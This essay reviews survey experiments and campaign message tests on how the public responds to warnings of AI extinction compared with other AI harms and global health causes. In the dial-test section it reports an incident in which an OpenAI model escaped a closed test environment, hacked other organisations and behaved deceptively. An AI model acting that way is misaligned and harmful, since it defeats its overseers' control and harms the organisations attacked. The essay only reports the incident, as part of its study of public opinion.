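Between 16% and 73% of Americans seem to fear extinction from AI, depending on the poll, and much of the difference appears to come from wording. Survey experiments can test the effect of wording directly. In 2024 Rethink Priorities published three pilot studies of the names and descriptions that effective altruists use for their causes, one of which covered both AI risk and global health. Small donors funded the work at first, and Open Philanthropy later added money. Open Philanthropy's *Rethink Priorities Effective Altruism Brand Strategy Research* describes a grant of $88,240 for experiments of this kind.

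### Moderate and controversial descriptions

In the first study in *Testing framings of EA and longtermism*, about 1,400 US adults read short descriptions of eight causes that didn't name them. Rethink Priorities wrote a moderate and a more controversial description of each cause and chose at random which one each person saw, so about 700 people read each version. Respondents then rated, on a seven-point scale, how much they liked or disliked a movement that promotes giving resources to each cause.

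The moderate description of AI risk was "Ensuring that advanced artificial intelligence is safe, through research and regulation." The controversial one described preventing possible threats from advanced AI, which "could threaten the extinction of humanity". For global health, the moderate description was "Improving healthcare access and economic conditions for the world's poorest populations." The controversial one described helping people in the poorest countries through "the most highly evidence-based interventions", such as malaria nets and cash transfers. Deworming fits the controversial description better, so the researchers evidently expected GiveWell's way of helping the poor to be less popular than a general promise of better healthcare.

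People generally liked the controversial versions less. The drop was large for factory farming and for digital sentience, the idea that future AI systems might be conscious and need protection. For climate change and pandemic preparedness, people liked the two versions equally. Rethink Priorities put AI risk and global health in neither group, which suggests that the wording made a moderate difference to both.

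The controversial description warned that future pandemics "could threaten the destruction of humanity", but this did not reduce support for the cause. Rethink Priorities suggests that after COVID-19 people may not find such a warning alarmist. If so, people don't object to extinction language in itself, and they may accept it more readily once they have seen a smaller version of the danger. Extinction language about AI could then have become more acceptable since 2024.

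The two AI descriptions also differ in more than the mention of extinction. Only the moderate one names research and regulation, so someone could prefer it because it offers a solution. A cleaner test would use the same sentence with and without the warning about extinction. Rethink Priorities recognised this problem and said larger studies would have to establish whether people dislike the word "extinction" or something else about a description, such as that it sounds too radical.

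Democrats liked every cause, including AI risk, more than Republicans did, and the gap was widest for climate change. This differs somewhat from the Pulse survey of the same year, in which AI risk had fairly consistent support across parties. The pilot asked about a *movement* that promotes giving, and Republicans may like such movements less, whatever the cause. Rethink Priorities noted no sign that wording mattered more to one party than to the other, but only a few hundred people from each party read each version, so it could easily have missed a modest difference.

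### Longtermism and its alternatives

Rethink Priorities' second study is relevant to Alexander's advice, in *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*, to stop opening with the far future. It randomly divided about 2,100 US adults into three groups. In the first, 690 people rated terms such as "longtermism" with no explanation, while 696 rated descriptions without the terms and 710 rated both together. "Existential risk reduction" and "global catastrophic risk reduction" shared a description, of a field that tries to reduce threats to civilisation from pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and dangerous technology. The terms also included "positive action", a vague phrase that few people would object to, as a baseline.

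Most terms did worse alone than with a description, mainly because more people stayed neutral about a phrase they didn't understand. The exceptions were "positive action", "effective giving" and "high impact giving", which sound good without any explanation. "Global catastrophic risk reduction" scored just below the two giving terms. "Existential security" did rather poorly and "longtermism" particularly poorly. Once people read the descriptions, they were positive about essentially everything except longtermism. Rethink Priorities also asked them to pick their favourite and least favourite items. More people picked longtermism as their least favourite than any other item, and fewer picked it as their favourite.

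The comparison was somewhat unfair to longtermism. The description of longtermism stated an abstract principle, that influencing a future "potentially hundreds or thousands of years away" is a key moral priority, while the description of catastrophic risk listed well-known dangers. In the discussion below the post, the researchers acknowledged that this difference might have affected the results and added that people may distrust a word ending in "-ism" because it sounds like an ideology. A fairer test would name the same dangers in both descriptions and change only the reason for preventing them. The study supports Alexander's advice to avoid the word "longtermism", but it doesn't test his preferred replacement, which is to warn people that AI might kill them.

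The third study was done in Britain, where about 1,200 adults rated a mixture of causes and broader ideas, each with a name and a description. The table gives the average ratings that Rethink Priorities quoted, where 7 means liking something "a great deal". It also gives the estimated share of people who would rate AI safety above each other item. As in the Pulse surveys, ties can make these shares look more decisive than they are.

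| Item | Average rating | Would rate AI safety higher |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 6.00 | – |
| Global catastrophic risk reduction | 5.95 | 51% |
| Effective giving | 5.65 | 61% |
| Longtermism | 4.75 | 78% |

Pandemic preparedness was level with the top two, while effective altruism and action on climate change were close to effective giving. Longtermism scored lowest, but still above the neutral point of 4, so on average people mildly approved of it. It did better among younger respondents, but still not well. People most wanted to learn more about global catastrophic risk reduction and AI safety. They were much less curious about pandemic preparedness, perhaps because they felt they already knew enough about it. Longtermism again came last.

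AI safety's first place is surprising, given that AI risk tied for last in Pulse when Americans rated their support for donations. The samples came from different countries, but the difference in questions probably matters more. People can like AI safety without committing to anything, and hardly anyone is against safety, whereas supporting donations implies a belief that charities can do something useful with the money. The British list also left out global health, cancer research and mental health. It did include effective giving, but that is a way of choosing charities and could lead a donor to fund malaria nets or AI research, so AI safety's lead over it doesn't show that people prefer AI safety to global health causes such as deworming.

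### What forecasters expected

To find out whether the results were predictable, Rethink Priorities opened six markets on Manifold, a website where people bet on forecasts. The researchers already knew the answers and asked only about statistically significant differences. Bettors favoured the right answer in two of the six markets. They expected Americans to prefer "global catastrophic risk reduction" to "existential security", and "existential risk reduction" to "longtermism". They wrongly expected Britons to like effective giving more than AI safety or pandemic preparedness, to like effective altruism more than global catastrophic risk reduction, and to be more interested in learning about pandemics than about AI.

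The bettors gave their favoured answers probabilities of 62% to 72%, so they should have got about four of the six right. That is too few forecasts to prove much, and three of the four mistakes came from the same belief, that people would prefer the idea of doing good effectively to that of preventing disasters. Gleiberman makes much the same assumption. The markets do support MacAskill's more general point that nobody can reliably choose a message without testing it.

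Rethink Priorities warned readers not to rely much on the pilots until larger studies had repeated them. The samples could detect only fairly large differences, and differences between age groups or parties are especially uncertain. Other descriptions of longtermism or effective giving might have done much better. Some arguments about future generations may still work despite the poor ratings for the word "longtermism", since the organisation's earlier tests had found that some messages worked much better than others.

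The pilots also did not reproduce how people usually come across a cause. In the second and third studies, each person rated several items and so probably compared them, whereas someone who sees a single advertisement has nothing to compare it with. Rethink Priorities planned to show each person one realistic advertisement and measure something more concrete than liking, such as whether they signed up to a mailing list.

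The researchers said they did not want advocates to disguise their beliefs to suit public taste, and that testing could help advocates explain those beliefs without putting people off unnecessarily. This is reasonable, but it doesn't entirely answer Gleiberman's complaint. A longtermist who learns that people like "AI safety" and dislike "longtermism" has an incentive to talk only about AI safety, even when longtermism is the reason they want public support.

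### The claim that talk of extinction is a distraction

Some critics think that talk of extinction does harm even when people believe it. In June 2023, shortly after the Center for AI Safety's statement, Nature's *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* argued that the idea of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to compete for it, which attracts investment and weakens the case for regulating AI companies. It also argued that the idea lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion.

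*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) calls the claim that talk of extinction draws attention away from AI's present harms the "Distraction Argument" and collects several versions. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru sees the extinction story as a diversion created by people who invest heavily in AI companies. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that companies use it to look responsible and escape pressure over the harm they do now, and that politicians use it to hide their failure to deal with present problems.

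These critics mostly worry about other harms from AI, such as biased decisions, but Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* extends the argument to problems outside AI, including climate change, pandemics and migration crises. It suggests that a dramatic subject can draw attention away from others because people and institutions have limited attention, and people take cues from one another about what deserves it. If this is right, AI could also draw attention away from global health.

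The argument returned with the warnings of September 2026. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, accepted that AI posed many real risks but said constant attention to "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" had made the situation worse. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, made the same complaint in Britain four days later. *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026), in the socialist magazine Jacobin, added that exaggerating what AI can do encourages people to use it in war and health care before it is ready.

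Others reply that people can care about both. Brauner and Chan (2023) made this case for a general audience in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, and the philosopher Huw Price (2024) answered Nature's editors directly in *Big bang, low bar*. Price starts from the risk-management rule that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. In 1986, NASA launched the space shuttle *Challenger* after engineers had warned that cold weather could make its seals fail, and all seven people on board died. For AI, where about eight billion lives are at stake, Price suggests the crude standard of commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident in ten million flights. Critics would have to be extremely sure that the danger from AI is unreal to dismiss it, and Price doubts that Nature's editors had the expertise to be that sure.

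This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the danger is too speculative to mention, but even if the danger is real, talking about it could draw attention from other problems. Price accepts that time and money are limited, and argues that this is a reason to deal with short-term and long-term risks together, since AI regulation has to cover both. That makes sense for two problems with the same technology, but it is less helpful for global health, because a regulator that checks AI systems for bias and dangerous abilities does not also pay for health programmes such as malaria nets.

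### What people worry about after reading about extinction

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested whether such talk distracts people. The experiments ran between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in total. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered the experiments, which means they recorded their predictions beforehand and could not choose them to fit the results.

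Hoes and Gilardi randomly divided participants into four groups. Three groups each read five news headlines, each with a short introductory text, on a single topic: catastrophic risks from AI, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. The fourth group read nothing. To keep the tone the same across topics, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*.

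Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing different outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how significant they would be. The table shows how the catastrophic headlines changed the ratings. Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 predictions, and a few of that many will look true by chance. The last column therefore uses their stricter results, which are adjusted for the number of tests.

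| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Change | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | No |
| Likelihood of present harms | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | No |
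| Likelihood of present harms | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact of present harms | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | Borderline |
| Impact of present harms | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | No |

People who read about catastrophe became slightly more worried about it, and on most measures they became no less worried about present harms and, if anything, more so. The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance after adjustment and did not recur in the larger third experiment. The third experiment's results are compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so any distracting effect on Americans must have been small. But the third experiment included no Britons, who made up half of the second, so an effect in Britain remains possible.

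Whatever they had read, participants thought AI was more able and more likely to cause present harms than existential ones. Yet they rated the impact of the two about equally. Someone who seriously imagined human extinction would presumably rate its impact much higher than that of biased decisions or misinformation. The similar ratings suggest that many people answered based on a general feeling about AI, which would also explain why headlines about one danger did not reduce concern about another.

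The findings persuaded at least some people, or confirmed a change of mind. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* quotes the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan as writing that he had been "wrong about the distraction argument" and had thought so for more than a year. Narayanan distinguishes the opinions of individuals, which Hoes and Gilardi measured, from the coalitions of campaigners that influence policy. He thinks the fear of distraction has proved unfounded for the coalitions too, since groups concerned with extinction and groups concerned with present harms have often benefited from each other's work. He gives President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI as an example.

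In University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said that discussion of long-term risks "is not automatically occurring at the expense" of attention to present ones, which is more cautious than the paper's title. Her caution is justified, because participants read a handful of headlines once and answered soon afterwards. They could also raise their rating of one danger without lowering another, whereas critics such as Nature's editors are worried about limited resources, including news coverage and legislators' time. Months of coverage could crowd out other subjects even if a few headlines do not.

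Both kinds of harm in the experiments came from AI, so the findings do not extend to global health. A story about AI destroying humanity may well make people more suspicious of AI in general, including its biases and its effect on jobs, but it gives them no reason to worry more about diseases such as parasitic worm infections. Nobody appears to have published an experiment on whether talk of AI extinction reduces support for health aid. Hoes and Gilardi asked some participants how important other social issues were, but their article analyses only the questions about AI. They have released their data, so other researchers could look for an effect on those issues.

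### Newer tests of wording, by party

Newer research on wording has mostly concerned AI regulation. In June 2026, AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) asked 1,007 likely American voters about federal oversight of advanced AI in eight ways. A majority supported each version, from 59% for testing the strongest models for threats to national security to 78% for compulsory safety standards when the alternative was no regulation. This is weaker evidence than an experiment because the questions described different policies as well as using different words, so we can't tell how much of the 19-point range came from wording.

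The same survey had a cleaner comparison about data centres. When the alternative was a local data centre with no rules for its AI, 57% preferred a ban. When the alternative included safety rules, support for the identically worded ban dropped to 38%. The alternative offered can therefore greatly affect support, as it did when British pollsters set aid against defence. Support for AI safety could easily differ depending on whether a question sets it against deworming or tax cuts.

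Which measures appealed most also depended on party:

| Share in favour | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| An off switch for the most powerful AI | 88% | 83% |
| Action by Congress on the risk of losing control of AI | 87% | 82% |
| No AI smarter than humans until companies can control it | 84% | 83% |
| Government-led safety standards | 67% | 61% |
| Cybersecurity requirements for developers | 65% | 71% |
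| Export controls on AI | 61% | 72% |
| National-security testing | 56% | 65% |
| Coordination with allies on standards | 55% | 49% |

The survey included only about 340 Republicans, so most of these gaps could be due to chance. The 11-point gap on export controls is the clearest exception. Still, Republicans were more favourable than Democrats to all three security measures, which fits Echelon's finding that national security was the most effective argument for foreign aid among Republicans. The same kind of argument may be the best way to present either cause to them. The first three measures had the highest support partly because people only had to agree or disagree with a statement and heard no objections.

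*UK Compass*, which surveyed 2,911 adults in Britain in December 2025, tested several ways of presenting AI regulation. Only one, reining in the power of technology billionaires, appealed to both Green and Reform voters, and most Reform voters preferred it to a pro-business alternative. This message draws on resentment of the very rich, which is close to Crary's complaint about rich donors, but it also appeals to voters on the right. It could help a campaign to regulate AI companies and hurt a charity that works on AI safety with money from the technology industry. Opponents could use the same resentment against global health programmes that depend on Bill Gates.

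Changing the wording may also matter less than making an extended argument. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports surveys taken before and after a March 2026 event at Harvard about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The event included a talk and a two-sided conversation. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Of those who knew little about the subject beforehand, 60% raised their estimates and none lowered them, while 20% of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised them.

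The share who thought reducing the risk should be a global priority rose only from 93% to 96%, or about three people. It had little room to rise because the audience had chosen to attend an event about AI extinction. There was also no comparison group, so some people may have raised their estimates because they guessed what the researchers were looking for. The event is poor evidence about voters in general, although it suggests that newcomers are easier to persuade than people who already know the arguments.

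Academic researchers have begun to use larger experiments, but on other aspects of AI. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy to find out why AI had not become a strongly polarising issue, focusing on its economic effects. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between imaginary policies whose features vary at random. The features were whether a regulation aimed to protect people from harm or to promote innovation, whether governments or companies would write the rules, and whether the rules would apply nationally or internationally.

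A conjoint experiment would be a good way to compare support for AI risk and global health. Researchers could show respondents pairs of government programmes, randomly varying the cause, the cost, who would benefit and whether the text mentioned extinction. Respondents would choose one programme from each pair, so the results would show how much each feature mattered when the two causes competed. With a large enough sample, they would also show whether mentioning extinction reduces support among Republicans, Democrats, both or neither.

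## Tests of campaign messages about AI risk

Campaigners need messages that make people act, for example by signing a petition or writing to a politician, and people may like a message without acting on it. Several groups have therefore tested whole messages about AI, with extinction as one of several themes. Extinction came last in two of these tests, one American and one British.

### Eighteen messages in order

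In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans online on 20 and 21 October 2025 to find out which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by contacting a local representative. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four messages at random, and the person picked the most and least compelling, a method called maximum difference scaling.

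Suppose the four messages are about jobs, children, inequality and extinction, and someone picks jobs as the most compelling and extinction as the least. That answer gives the order of five of the six possible pairs, because jobs ranks above the other three and both children and inequality rank above extinction. Only the order of children and inequality is unknown. In the simplest form of scoring, the jobs message gains a point, the extinction message loses one and the other two get nothing. The researchers then divide each message's total by the number of times it appeared, about 3,500 in this survey. A message picked as the most compelling 1,200 times and the least compelling 500 times would score 700 divided by 3,500, or +0.2.

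This stops people from calling everything important. But each answer adds and subtracts the same number of points, so some messages must score below zero even if people found all 18 persuasive. A theme in last place is less persuasive than the others on the list but may still persuade many people.

Jobs came first and children second, with weapons of mass destruction some way behind. People more often picked the messages on inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least compelling, and existential risk had the lowest score of all. The order varied somewhat by age:

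- Among people aged 18 to 24, existential risk came fourth of the six themes, its best reported result.
- People aged 25 to 34 responded most strongly to inequality.
- People aged 35 to 44 paid more attention to mental health than other groups did.
- People aged 65 and over with adult children were the most responsive to messages about children and jobs.

The result for the youngest group only weakly supports the expectation that Alexander's message about personal danger would appeal most to the young. Trippenbach and colleagues report one clear difference by vote. Messages about weapons appealed mainly to 2024 Trump voters and to the oldest respondents. Weapons of mass destruction are also a catastrophic risk, so Trump voters were evidently open to messages about a huge disaster if it came from a familiar kind of enemy.

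Three messages are a small sample of a theme. The average for mental health was low largely because of one message, in which a speaker said AI had been a good therapist but had ended up making them doubt what was real. Without it, the theme's average was about zero. Other existential risk messages might also have done better, although Trippenbach and colleagues found that a message's theme generally mattered more than its style.

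The low score for inequality is surprising, because resentment of the rich is common in other surveys, including *UK Compass*. In the Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, one of the two statements American voters agreed with most was that AI is helping to install "a rich and powerful elite". People can agree with a complaint about billionaires and still find a warning about their own job a better reason to contact a politician.

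Even the strong result for jobs may not lead to much action. People in Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups said they cared deeply about their jobs, but few connected this with politics, and many thought it was up to them to retrain. Messages about jobs can also win support by exaggerating. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), by the Washington technology think tank ITIF, criticises a test that the polling firm Blue Rose Research ran on a political advertisement. The advertisement claimed that AI would eliminate 75% of jobs within five years, a figure that ITIF says no credible research supports. Such a test can show that a claim wins votes, but opponents in a real campaign would attack the figure.

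The authors work for the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and their paper openly aims to mobilise the public on AI. They therefore have a reason to want a message that works, but no obvious reason to want the extinction message to come last. They write that early warnings of mortal danger moved all of them to act, and they suspect this makes them unusual.

### Three proposed psychological barriers

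Trippenbach and colleagues suggest three reasons why warnings about extinction fail to move people. First, people avoid thinking about their own death. According to terror management theory in psychology, reminders of death make people defend their existing beliefs and push the reminder away. Second, people underestimate exponential growth, so a story in which AI rapidly improves itself feels unrealistic. Third, people engage most with information they can relate to their own lives, and nobody has experienced an AI takeover.

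The ranking records which messages people chose but not why, so it doesn't test any of these explanations. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they are inferring from research on other subjects. A proper test would change one thing at a time, for example by describing the same AI disaster with and without any mention of death.

Trippenbach and colleagues' own evidence counts somewhat against the first explanation. Weapons of mass destruction also bring death to mind, yet messages about them did better than those about existential risk. The paper also mentions *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that influenced public opinion although it was full of death. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that viewers knew about Hiroshima and many had lived through the Second World War, so the danger was not remote from their experience. This is a good answer, but it relies mainly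 on the third barrier. If familiarity decides whether people listen, a campaign could talk about mass death as long as it could point to a real event.

The reasons people gave for rejecting the 2023 statement also fit the third barrier better than the first. Rethink Priorities found that people who said AI was not yet a threat often also mentioned other priorities, and many of them argued that other dangers were more imminent. They may have been unconsciously avoiding the thought of death, but disbelief and a sense that the danger is far off are simpler explanations.

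Google searches give some support to the idea that concrete harm gets more attention. Worldwide searches for "AI extinction" peaked briefly when the Center for AI Safety published its statement in May 2023, but searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero. Searches for "AI regulation" rose in August 2025, when the press covered the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who had been confiding in a chatbot. As Trippenbach and colleagues accept, searches are a poor guide to lasting political interest because they jump with the news.

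The paper recommends that campaigners begin with jobs, children and relationships, then use the pressure this creates to win broader rules. A law passed after a suicide linked to a chatbot might require companies to test systems before release, submit to independent audits and protect whistleblowers. A regulator empowered to enforce these requirements could later use them against catastrophic risks. The paper compares this approach to environmental policy, which grew out of separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy.

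This plan resembles the funnel that Gleiberman accused effective altruists of using, except that it draws people in with concerns about chatbots and jobs instead of poverty. It is less deceptive if the rules address the harm people complained about, and the paper describes the strategy publicly. But it also raises MacAskill's worry about people accepting a conclusion without the reasons for it. Trippenbach and colleagues admit that a campaign about children might stop at age limits for chatbots, which would do nothing about extinction.

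### A British trial with a real petition

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, has run a stronger test, which randomly assigned people to read about different harms from AI and then measured how willing they were to act. It planned to record real actions, such as signing a petition, as well as intentions, according to Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk experimental message testing*. The essay *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* says that the trial took place in March 2026 with 3,467 British adults, and that Social Change Lab registered its methods in advance.

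The trial compared 11 arguments. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58 and damage to relationships 38. Human extinction scored lowest, at 14. The scores are relative, so 14 doesn't mean that 14% of readers were willing to act. More than a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. Signing is better evidence of support than a promise to sign, though it takes little effort, especially for someone already taking a survey.

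Jobs ranked first in the American test but well behind the environment in the British one. The American test had no environmental theme, so it did not compare the two. The British result also fits the American focus groups, in which people worried about their jobs but did not see them as a political matter. Extinction ranked last in both tests, which used different methods in different countries, so that result is unlikely to be a quirk of either test.

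Social Change Lab's account of the trial, republished by ZNetwork as *The Data Center Fight Is Going Global*, reports that anger was the emotion most strongly associated with action, ahead of fear and anxiety. This part of the trial is weaker because anger, unlike the arguments, could not be assigned at random. People who already disliked AI companies may have been both angrier and more willing to sign. In the year before the trial, Social Change Lab also received money from the Climate Emergency Fund, which pays for campaigns against data centres. Registering the methods in advance limits how much this could have affected the results, but the funder benefits from the finding that arguments about environmental harm work best.

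*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports the same pattern in real campaigns. About 300 people came to a London march by PauseAI in February 2026, the largest protest yet by a group that campaigns on extinction. A petition against one data centre in a small town in Pennsylvania collected more than 1,800 signatures, and the project collapsed. The comparison is unfair, since joining a march takes much more effort than signing a petition. The residents also had better reason to think their signatures would count, because a town council can reject a data centre, while no local official can prevent human extinction.

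### Dial tests before and after a real incident

In a dial test, people turn a dial up or down as they listen to a script, so researchers can see which passages they like. The research firm Engagious ran two rounds of these tests in July and August 2026 with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Engagious reported the results in *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026).

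The first-round script used warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies, as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Between the rounds, news emerged that an OpenAI model had escaped from a closed test environment, hacked other organisations and behaved deceptively. Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of this incident, and both liberals and conservatives found catastrophic risk much more believable. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified.

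This supports the third barrier that Trippenbach and colleagues propose, and suggests a way around it. People who had dismissed the danger as speculation took it seriously once they knew something similar had already happened. However, the script also changed in other ways between the rounds. The new version included an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction, which led people to bring up films such as *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. It also replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which AI users didn't think applied to them, with the claim that AI is dehumanising. Any of these changes could have made the later groups more receptive.

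The script that worked began with present problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children. It then described the incident, moved on to future catastrophes and ended with proposed laws. Like Trippenbach and colleagues, Engagious would start with everyday harms, but its script still includes the threat that AI acting on its own could pose to humans. Alexander advised opening with that threat.

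Participants in the first round supported six specific policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The policies included government testing of AI systems, a duty for companies to report incidents, a "kill switch" and tighter export controls on AI chips. Conservatives accepted these policies more readily than "more regulation" in general, because they distrusted bureaucracy. Some liberals doubted that the government would enforce the rules competently. Conservatives were more worried about China, and some of the men feared that American rules would leave China free to do as it liked. Most of those men favoured a binding international agreement, which is more ambitious than any of the six policies.

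Engagious also tested a script in favour of AI, and participants didn't believe many of its promises about health, food and economic growth. This result should be treated with caution, since AI companies with large advertising budgets would presumably write a better script.

Focus groups are good for learning why an argument fails, for instance that conservatives don't trust technology executives, but they can't show what share of the population holds a view. They are small, organisers choose participants to fit a type, and participants influence one another. These groups consisted of conservatives and liberals, so they also provide little evidence about moderates. Measuring how many conservatives distrust the executives, and how much the incident changes their minds, would require a survey experiment in which some people read about the executives, others about the incident, and others nothing.

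### What a longer case for extinction can do

Messages about extinction can change minds even when messages on other themes do better. Some of the clearest evidence comes from *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a study of whether describing AI in human terms affects opinion. Most participants read fairly neutral articles about AI, but 97 read excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and other severe harms. One article compared the power of future AI to that of nuclear weapons. Participants answered questions on subjects such as human control, jobs and safety testing before and after reading, and the researchers excluded anyone who failed a comprehension test.

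The warnings substantially changed people's views, whereas describing AI in human terms made little or no difference. Hou and colleagues assigned the articles at random, so the texts are the most likely cause. But they were testing whether a single session could change opinions at all, and did not compare the articles about catastrophe with a similar set about jobs or children. They also measured opinions shortly after people had carefully read several pages, and few voters read a leaflet that carefully.

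Noah Wilson found similar results in a small pilot study with a much shorter text. After a three-minute article on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, 52% of readers said they were moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks, and 56% said they were more supportive of federal regulation. Such self-reported changes are risky to rely on, because readers can easily guess which answer the researcher hopes for.

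Stories may work better than explanations. *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* reports a study in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read one of several stories about harm from AI. All the stories increased concern, but those about an identifiable victim increased it significantly more than those that gave statistics, apparently because readers found them more vivid. This is a much bigger difficulty for campaigns about extinction, which has no victim yet, than for global health charities, which can show donors a particular child with worms and the pill that will cure her.

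The audience at the Harvard event in March 2026 heard a much fuller argument. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised objections, including that systems trained on human writing may be better at understanding human values. About 180 people attended, of whom 129 answered the survey beforehand, 113 answered it afterwards, and 89 did both.

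The rise in the median estimate of the risk, from 50% to 70%, makes the change look larger than it was. People chose from seven ranges, and the median moved up by one, from 40–60% to 60–80%. The average rose by only about six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 chose the same range both times. The effect depended on how much people already knew:

| Familiarity with the subject beforehand | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
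|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers may plausibly be easier to persuade, but the evidence for this in the first group comes from nine people who raised their estimates, and the fall among experts comes from two people. Soares and Kestin wrote up the results, so the speaker helped to assess his own talk. Forty people answered only the first survey, and if unconvinced people were more likely to leave early or ignore the second, the talk would look more persuasive than it was.

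Almost everyone in the audience already agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement, but the share who agreed strongly rose from 73% to 85%. This audience was unusual even for Harvard, where only about 40% of 273 undergraduates surveyed in 2024 agreed with the statement, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median estimate of 5% for extinction or severe disempowerment, a tenth of this audience's estimate before Soares spoke. The event shows that an hour of argument can make sympathetic people more certain, which may help a campaign recruit activists.

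### Whether extinction would still come last

Trippenbach and colleagues, Social Change Lab and Engagious all ran their tests before September 2026, when Coxon's resignation made extinction a leading news story. Warnings about extinction would probably do better now. In August, most of Engagious's participants had not heard of the incident that changed their minds, and many more Americans will have heard of it since. Coxon also accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives, which gives the public someone to blame. If Social Change Lab is right that anger leads to action, a message that accuses particular companies might do better than one about an impersonal danger, though the lab's trial did not compare the two.

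The other themes have also become stronger. In a late September AP-NORC poll, about as many Americans said the government should protect workers from AI as said it should keep AI under human control. Concern about extinction could therefore grow considerably without outranking concern about jobs. Repeating the October 2025 test with the same 18 messages would show whether the extinction message has moved up the ranking. A randomised trial with a control group that reads no message would be needed to show whether it gets more people to act.

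Any improvement may be greater among Democrats. Much of the news in September consisted of warnings from people inside AI companies, the kind of argument that had failed with the conservatives Engagious studied. This could be one reason Democrats were more worried than Republicans by the end of the month, although Trump's dismissal of the danger is at least as likely an explanation. A campaign that wants Republican support would probably do better to describe what an AI system has already done, or how an enemy could use one, than to quote the head of an AI company.

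Engagious's participants supported stricter rules for AI companies whether or not they feared extinction, so that fear may hardly matter to a campaign that wants only such rules. It matters more when a campaign asks for donations or public money for alignment research. Someone who signed a petition because of a data centre or a child's chatbot has no obvious reason to pay for that research, or to put it ahead of medicine for the poor.

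## Surveys of politicians, officials and other leaders

Legislators and officials decide whether public money goes to alignment research, medicine for poor countries or neither, so the views of a few hundred of them may matter more than those of millions of mildly worried voters. Leaders are also much harder to survey than the public. Pollsters have asked some of them about AI, usually about jobs, misinformation or regulation. Nobody appears to have published a survey asking national legislators how likely AI is to cause human extinction, or whether preventing it deserves more money than global health.

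### American local officials before and after ChatGPT

The most detailed survey is of local officials, who have little power over either cause. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 524 elected officials from American counties, municipalities and townships in spring 2022 and another 504 a year later. ChatGPT came out between the two waves. CivicPulse, a non-profit that specialises in surveying officials, drew random samples from places with more than 1,000 residents. About 57% of respondents were Republicans and 36% were Democrats.

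Most officials expected AI to increase surveillance (83%) and misinformation (69%) between 2025 and 2050, and 62% expected it to speed up innovation. While 48% expected fewer jobs in their area, 17% expected more. Hatz and colleagues did not ask about extinction, and their question closest to catastrophic risk was about war between great powers. In response, 56% said AI would make such a war more likely, and about a quarter said they didn't know.

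Support for regulation rose sharply between the two waves:

| Agree that government should regulate AI | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| All officials | 56% | 74% |
| Democrats | 75% | 84% |
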